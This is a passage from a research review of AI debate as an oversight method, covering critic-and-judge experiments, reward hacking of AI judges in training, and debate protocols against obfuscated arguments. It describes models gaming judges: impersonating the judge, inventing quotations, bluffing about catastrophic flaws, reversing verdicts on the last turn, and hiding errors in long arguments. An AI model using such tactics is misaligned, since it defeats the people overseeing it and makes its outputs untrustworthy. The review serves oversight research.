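| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
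| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. The critic usually gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that broke the program or an example grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

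Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer. The debaters in those pairings, like all the others in the experiment, were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage isn't enough by itself.

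The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 78 per cent of these verdicts, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 per cent of verdicts without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell, from over 60 per cent to between 25 and 53 per cent.

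Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment didn't test cases where only one held. Elasky and colleagues regard the rule as a hypothesis and recommend that developers test the critic and judge on questions with known answers before relying on the judge's verdicts.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so the judge did about as well as it would have by copying the critic. That may be good enough while the critic's task is to be right, but it becomes risky when training rewards the critic for something else.

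Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, the judge in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help as much on the programming problems, so the gain there didn't come just from running another model. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one independent critique and a verdict. They did not test whether later speeches are useful in training.

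### Training with and without a critic

During training, a model may learn judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems with no critic and a judge that did not change during training. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The wrong answers often looked ordinary. For example, a stronger judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41, an error that a critic could have pointed out in one sentence.

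*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can stop judge hacking. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than people supplies the rewards. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about hidden stories. In the new experiment, Alice chose her own answers to competition mathematics problems, and nothing was hidden.

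Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

1. Alice reasons in private and then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and took away reward in proportion to any excess.
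3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the model that plays both roles. About half of each batch trains it as Alice and half as Bob.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that rewarded Alice for matching the true answer. They measured accuracy against the true answers in all three cases, but only the last used those answers in training.

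| What decides Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Training with rewards based on the true answers shows how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. It scored 77.30 per cent, compared with 72.63 per cent for training without a critic, a gap of 4.67 percentage points. Adding Bob as the critic raised the score to 74.74 per cent, so debate recovered 2.11 points, or about 45 per cent, of the gap.

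The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether she was right. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers would use such training where they don't have the true answers, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

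The comparison combines three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 per cent chance that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak.

Without a critic, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in her comments. She did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

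Such tricks may spread easily because the same one works on many problems, whereas mathematical skill has to fit the problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, training on true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while training against the judge was less affected. They concluded that learning to fool a judge generalises more easily than learning to do the mathematics correctly, so even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of damage.

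Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up the hacking. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

### Rewards against instructions

In most runs, Bob's prompt was to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only errors that matter. His reward gave him the opposite incentive, since he earned nothing when all eight votes went to Alice. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. A prompt asking for the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour. Developers who want a critic that is free to agree therefore have to change its reward as well as its instructions.

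Rewards also taught Alice to ignore bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but her peak accuracy was close to normal with or without a critic. This is only a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model, because an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to unlearn than a goal that a model acquired during earlier training.

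### How the critic hacks the judge

As the researchers had hoped, Bob pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims. But he also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number was meant to be real or complex. Quibbling sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

The word limits prevented much worse behaviour. In early experiments without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The paper concludes that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

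One likely reason for the collapse is that correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward when the judge rejects them all, so Alice no longer had anything to learn from.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play. He sees Alice's solution before he decides how to attack it, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack. They think this is partly good, since only Alice's first answer matters after training and it should withstand strong criticism. On this view, it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. But they were still concerned by critiques that told the judge, in bold type and capital letters, that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

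The word limits also have a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. If Bob can't explain it, Alice can learn to make that kind of mistake. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The judge's task also made honest criticism harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. This loses some of the advantage of a debate in which a single exposed error decides the winner.

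In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob. When they rewarded him for correctly classifying her solutions, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspected that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. A critic can therefore recognise a mistake but fail to communicate it, as Saunders and colleagues' models apparently did.

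### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without Bob, Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

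The debates themselves were less impressive. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed him. Alice learned to reply with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw her reply, so the exchange may have helped. Software that matches quotations against Alice's solution would stop the invented ones, but not the false claims about the problem.

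Wang's results suggest that a judge's quality matters more than its lead over the proposer. Across 12 pairings without a critic, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its proposer was fooled 3.5 times sooner, apparently because it was the weaker judge. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the proposer.

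### Two experiments with different results

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both proposer and critic. They trained Qwen3-30B on questions from MATH, an older set of competition problems, and used the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose. In an illustrative set of runs, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers.

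But the judge got worse during training, because it increasingly rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, even correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first said the solution seemed correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer improved even though the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, points out that a judge doesn't have to be accurate for training to work, as long as its verdicts favour correct answers on average. Suppose a hostile critic brings the judge's acceptance rate down to 20 per cent for correct answers and 5 per cent for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but it is still four times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so training still rewards the proposer for being right. If both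 rates fell to zero, the proposer would get no reward for either and would have no incentive to be right.

Gould and colleagues (2026), working with Arcadia Alignment, tested whether the critic needs training at all. They imitated training by selecting from many samples.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 answers to a question and 50 critiques of each answer. In some tests, it also writes 20 replies to each critique.
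2. A weaker judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct after reading each exchange.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the method favours the critiques that lower the judge's estimate most.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, it favours the answers that keep the highest estimates after criticism.

The researchers could vary how strongly they selected each side's output, which is difficult in real training. The full procedure took 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $500 per question, so the main tests used only 28 questions. These were programming problems, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

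Without a critic, selecting the answers that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy further on any of the three tasks. A follow-up analysis suggested that averaging the judge's estimate over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging one helped very little, except on programming problems with replies.

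The average hides large differences between questions. Stronger selection helped on programming problems where the critic could sometimes find a numerical counterexample. In one, a marker moves at random along a line of three points, starting in the middle, until it has visited both ends. The proposer's formula gave an average of 6 moves. In a weak critique, the critic also got 6 and found no fault, and the judge gave the formula a 59 per cent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic got 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

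The correct average is 5. The marker reaches one end in one move. Each trip back to the middle and out again then takes two moves and reaches the other end half the time, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The stronger critic was right that the formula was wrong, but its counterexample also contained a mistake. The judge could only answer yes or no, so it could not work through the calculation. A proposer who had given the correct answer might have lost to the same argument.

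### Why the results differ

The four experiments used critics in different ways.

| | Elasky and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Programming, puzzles | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles, formal proofs |
| The critic's aim | To assess the answer, with freedom to agree | To get the answer rejected | To get the answer rejected | To attack the answer and never concede |
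| How the debaters improve | They don't | Training in both roles | Training in both roles | Selection from many samples |
| Effect of a critic | Better verdicts in three of five pairings | A higher peak, and accuracy that lasted | Higher accuracy, but worse verdicts | Higher accuracy |

**Trained and fixed critics.** Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The difference may come from how long the proposer has to adapt. Arcadia Alignment used selection, which works on one question at a time and can only find tricks that the original model already sometimes produces. Training can build up a trick over many steps and apply it to every question. An ordinary critic may therefore be good enough until the proposer learns to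 get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suspected that its questions were too easy, or its selection too weak, to reveal the benefit of a better critic.

**How often the proposer is right.** Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Kenton and colleagues' own model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. A high success rate probably encourages false criticism. If nine out of ten answers are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections can honestly win at most one debate in ten. If a third of the answers are wrong, looking for real mistakes earns much more reward.

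Kenton and colleagues limited their critics to 150 words. Without a limit, these critics also dominated the debate, so the positive result depends partly on a rule that the researchers added after seeing the critic cheat. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much and always made the final statement. Wells and colleagues considered making the final statements simultaneous, or heavily penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is false, but had not tested either change.

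Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference, while Kenton and colleagues found that they helped only the weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, replies improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs.

A reply is most useful when the critic has made a false accusation and the judge can't see through it alone. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with an answer, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of bad answers, so the proposer had few false accusations to rebut. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every answer, even correct ones, so a reply could correct their false accusations. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge accepted many of Bob's bluffs, whereas the normal judge worked through the mathematics itself.

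The judge's lack of reasoning can't fully explain Arcadia Alignment's result. When the researchers let the judge reason before its verdict on programming problems, replies were about as useful as before.

Replies can also help a proposer that is wrong. Arcadia Alignment told the proposer never to concede, so the proposer defended false proofs as firmly as correct ones. On the Lean questions, replies made the judge more likely to accept the answers that the method selected, but fewer of those answers were correct. Letting the proposer think longer before it answered worked better on these questions than adding a debate.

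## Rules for arguments too large to check

Repeatedly halving a dispute works only if Bob can tell which half contains the mistake. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 16, he could count the primes in each half himself. Barnes and colleagues found in their physics debates that a dishonest debater can defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can find. Bob then loses even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

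### How a mistake stays hidden

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the factors of a very large number. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Finding them is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty.

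Alice claims that the product is prime. She splits the numbers that could be its smaller factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which range to challenge, so he guesses. Alice splits that range in two, and he guesses again. If the two ranges always look equally likely, the chance that his range still contains the factor after ten rounds is less than one in 1,000, and it takes about 1,000 rounds to reach a single number. The judge then finds that this number doesn't divide the product, and Alice wins.

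Such arguments are possible on other subjects too. To defend a false claim, Alice picks a statement that neither debater can settle. She asserts that the statement is true and that it implies her claim. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. She can split each assertion again in the same way until any single piece is almost certainly true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that trained debaters might learn to use it.

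Bob can honestly tell the judge that one of the steps must be wrong, although he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Checking one random step would rarely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because in a 1,000-step argument with one mistake, that step would be correct 999 times in 1,000. If the judge believes Bob, the judge will reject many true conclusions, and if the judge believes Alice, the judge will accept many false ones.

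Better evidence doesn't solve this. A quotation or a test result can settle the last step of the debate beyond doubt, but that step is usually true. Red teaming helps if the attacker can try every step, as it probably can with 1,000 of them, but even a trillion attempts would make no difference against the 300-digit factors. Cross-examination doesn't help either. Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the mistake is, so Alice's copies have nothing to contradict each other about.

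A judge can still rely on a large argument if the debaters can go through all of it, or if one mistake wouldn't overturn it. Theorists have designed protocols for both cases.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires the whole argument to be written out. The debaters follow an agreed procedure, such as a research plan, in which some steps call for human judgement.

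1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob goes through her results and names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, using the earlier results it depends on. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Alice can't hide a mistake here, because every step is small enough for Bob to redo. The name "doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a feasible amount of work to do. If the procedure takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is. For example, a developer could train a model to write legal contracts by showing a rater only a few disputed sentences from each contract.

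People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as probabilistic. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that it is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. If he doesn't object, the debaters draw a random number together, so that neither can rig it, to decide whether the study counts as flawed.

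This version assumes that small errors in individual judgements have little effect on the final answer. The average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd doesn't, since changing one answer reverses the result. A more sensitive procedure requires more human judgements in the debate, but the number doesn't grow with the procedure's length. The honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate makes the majority result more reliable.

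The drawback is that debaters must write a lot. If Alice has changed a large computer program, she must explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method doesn't work for conclusions that can't be argued in writing at a manageable length. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step.

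### How little the judge has to read

Alice can write everything down while taking up very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly.

Suppose a computation consists of a million simple operations, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down every result, and Bob points to one he disputes. His message takes 20 bits, because 20 bits can number a million items. The judge reads the message, the disputed result and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits. For a trillion operations, the total is only 43.

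Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a similar logarithmic rule holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. They also proved that the judge can't get by with reading far fewer bits. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and choosing which bits to read at random saves at most about three.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake and obfuscation never arises. They also assume that the judge follows a fixed procedure that both debaters know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges, such as large language models, as open problems. Reading a bit takes far less effort than deciding whether a study is flawed, so the totals are a poor guide to the hours a human judge would need.

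### Making Alice find the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob says how likely he thinks each of Alice's claims is, and she has to show that his estimates are wrong. He no longer has to locate the mistake in her argument, which she doesn't have to write out in full.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
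2. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. A fixed rule compares these estimates with his earlier one. If they disagree in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses points.
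5. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate continues from there, with more points at stake in each round.
6. At the end, the judge decides a single sub-claim, and the players score points according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. These estimates fit his view that the whole claim is false. Alice now has to pick a sub-claim on which he is badly wrong. She will usually pick a true one, which he rated 90 per cent likely to be true, so his error is only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake the same way in the next round, his error falls to 1 point at most. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost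 nothing.

A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten sub-claims are true, he can insist that one of them is false and again be off by only 10 percentage points on each. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Ten sub-claims that must all be true have a ρ of 10, so 10 per cent doubt about each can be enough to reject the conclusion.

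If Alice has a stable breakdown and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she can win by being honest. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low, even when her breakdown is unstable. Instability can therefore make a true claim lose without helping a false one win, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety.

The guarantee against lying is weaker than it may sound:

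- It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some false answers.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In game theory this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.
- The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that uses the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.
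- The bound on Bob's computing costs includes a factor of 8 to the power of the number of sub-claims. With three sub-claims this is 512, and with ten it is about a billion, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

The theorem itself has also changed. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error that came from the original definition of stability.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the first version in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes responded in the comments. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it solved her original examples. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was also accepting long honest arguments, and an honest argument still loses if it needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem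 is.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models with this protocol, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reading questions from QuALITY. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors, but neither improved reliably. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent in a sample debate.

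Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training. But models this small may be too weak to break down a claim sensibly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments. They don't think their result refutes the theory.

### Testing whether one mistake would matter

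In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims, and no longer has to estimate whether they are true.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed on a rule for getting from the sub-claims to the claim, such as "most of them must be true". If her answers don't support her claim under this rule, she loses.
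3. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides one sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the AI agent that writes a social-science paper. The agent, Alice, has to defend a statistical assumption. Suppose everyone will accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 600 published papers on the subject, and Alice says that 400 of them meet this standard.

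If the assumption fails the test, at most 300 papers meet the standard, so at least 100 of the 400 that Alice counted (one-sixth of all the papers) must be false examples. If Bob picks one of her 400 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. His chance is the same even if neither of them knows which examples are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the mistakes.

The judge may be unable to assess a whole paper, so the debate can go down another level. Alice divides her claim about the chosen paper into sub-claims, and Bob picks one. If this breakdown is equally robust, his chance of reaching a false sub-claim is at least 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. Alice could get away with her lie in most single debates. But if the developer repeats the debate 47 times with new random choices, her chance of getting through all of them is at most (15/16)⁴⁷, or about 5 per cent. The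 judge makes 47 small decisions, whereas checking everything would take 360,000 if each paper also had 600 sub-claims.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. If one of the 50 is a false example, she loses her majority. A random check would find it only 1 time in 50, or 1 time in 2,500 if the argument has two equally fragile levels. Under the new rules, Bob can point out that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses without any check of the papers, even though she might have been right. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy human judgements shouldn't depend on every one of them being correct.

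To measure sensitivity, Bob first considers every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He then gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, making the total of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every such set add up to at least 1. This total is the sensitivity, ρ. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

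If Alice's conclusion is false, her actual mistakes form one of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. His chance of picking a mistake is therefore at least 1/ρ.

For the 600 papers, it takes at least 100 mistakes to overturn the conclusion, so Bob can give each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100, and ρ is 4. For the 50 papers out of 99, a mistake in any one of the 50 can overturn the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

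The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose everyone agrees that a bridge is safe if the engineer's load calculation is correct and at least two of three inspections found no damage. Alice says that the calculation is correct and that all three inspections were clean. An error in the calculation would overturn her conclusion, and so would errors about any two inspections. Bob gives the calculation a weight of 1 and each inspection a weight of ½, for a total of 2.5. He then picks one claim to check, choosing the calculation 40 per cent of the time and each inspection 20 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a mistake.

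If Alice has a breakdown within the sensitivity limit and can answer all its sub-claims, she can win by being honest, whatever Bob does. If her answer is false, Bob can catch her by following the instructions, whatever she does. With *d* levels, his chance of catching her in one debate is at least 1/ρ^*d*, and repeating the debate enough times brings his chance of catching her at least once as close to certainty as the developer wants. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is best regardless of how the other plays.

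This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee covers each individual question instead of an average, and Bob can use the same method against every opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they did not train any models. The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie takes about 3,000 debates.

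Li and colleagues also proved that even a cleverer protocol can't avoid needing many judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but can't examine how people arrive at them. If every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any such protocol that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* judgements. In the two-level example, this minimum is 15, while Li and colleagues' protocol uses 47.

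The proof compares two possible worlds in which people would judge a few of the smallest sub-claims differently, enough to reverse the final answer. With too few questions, the protocol will probably miss all of these sub-claims, so it can't distinguish the two worlds. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire breakdown.

The total includes both the judgements people make and those Bob predicts, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound. It needs very few judgements from people, but Bob has to work through the whole argument first.

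To do better, a protocol would need to use information about how human judgements relate to one another. Theorists have obtained much stronger results for computer programs by using the program's code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with a human judge, but they think a smaller departure from the black-box assumption might help.

### Learning to debate from verdicts alone

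These proofs show that good strategies exist, but not that a model would learn them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, studies debaters that start without knowing how the judge decides. In each round they receive a new question, Alice answers it, both sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. The paper counts how many of Alice's answers are wrong.

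In earlier theory, Bob's goal is to minimise the number of debates he loses in the worst case. But in the worst case, Alice always gives the right answer and an argument that nobody can refute, so Bob loses every time. By this standard, all his strategies are equally good, including agreeing with everything.

In one example, Alice can use one of two arguments. The first proves the true answer, but if she uses the second, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a 1 in 4 chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, in which case she never has a reason to change. The solution is to measure Bob's regret, which ignores debates he could not have won. Bob then has to object, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

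Even with this correction, competition isn't always the best way to learn. In another example, competing debaters can meet the new standard and still get half of the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make at most one mistake. The example is artificial and assumes that both debaters want the right answer, so it doesn't show that cooperation would be safe with a debater that prefers to deceive.

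The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a few wrong labels cause about as many extra mistakes. In debate, if cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions could therefore produce a debater who is wrong far more often.

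### What the proofs assume

The protocols put their demands in different places.

| Protocol | Debaters' computing power | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the dispute (2018) | Unlimited | Correct on the final step | Breaks down into steps that the judge can check |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side can work through the whole argument; the liar may have unlimited power | Correct on one step, or a fair sample of people's opinions | Has a complete written argument that people could check |
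| Debate query complexity | Unlimited | Follows a procedure that both debaters know | Has an answer that debate can efficiently decide |
| Prover-estimator debate | Similar, with somewhat more for Bob | Correct on the final sub-claim | Has a stable breakdown that Alice can answer |
| Sensitivity-based debate (Li and colleagues) | An honest Alice can answer the sub-claims, and Bob can calculate sensitivity | Correct on the final sub-claim | Has a breakdown below the sensitivity limit |

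Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Scientific conclusions that rest on many independent studies may have them. A mathematical proof usually doesn't, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest.

Barnes hopes that obfuscated arguments will prove hard to construct in practice, or that honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. Honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

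The majority-of-papers example also depends on the list of papers and on the rule. If Alice leaves out 200 papers that contradict her, two-thirds of the remaining ones may support her, and Bob's random checks will find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that a breakdown is valid, but the AI tools that searched for articles on the Spanish plume missed more than half of them. If most of the literature is mistaken, even an honest debate under this rule will reach the wrong conclusion.

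The last three proofs in the table assume that the judge's answers are correct. If a judge wrongly rejects one true sub-claim in 50, an honest Alice has about a 61 per cent chance of losing at least once over 47 debates, so a developer couldn't treat a single loss as proof of a lie. Allowing a few losses and running more debates would help if the judge's mistakes were random.

Repetition doesn't remove a systematic bias. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, gave the example of judges who find pleasant claims more believable than unpleasant ones. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob loses points for disagreeing with the judge, which he will do if his estimates follow the evidence, and for contradicting himself, which he may do if they follow the judge's bias.

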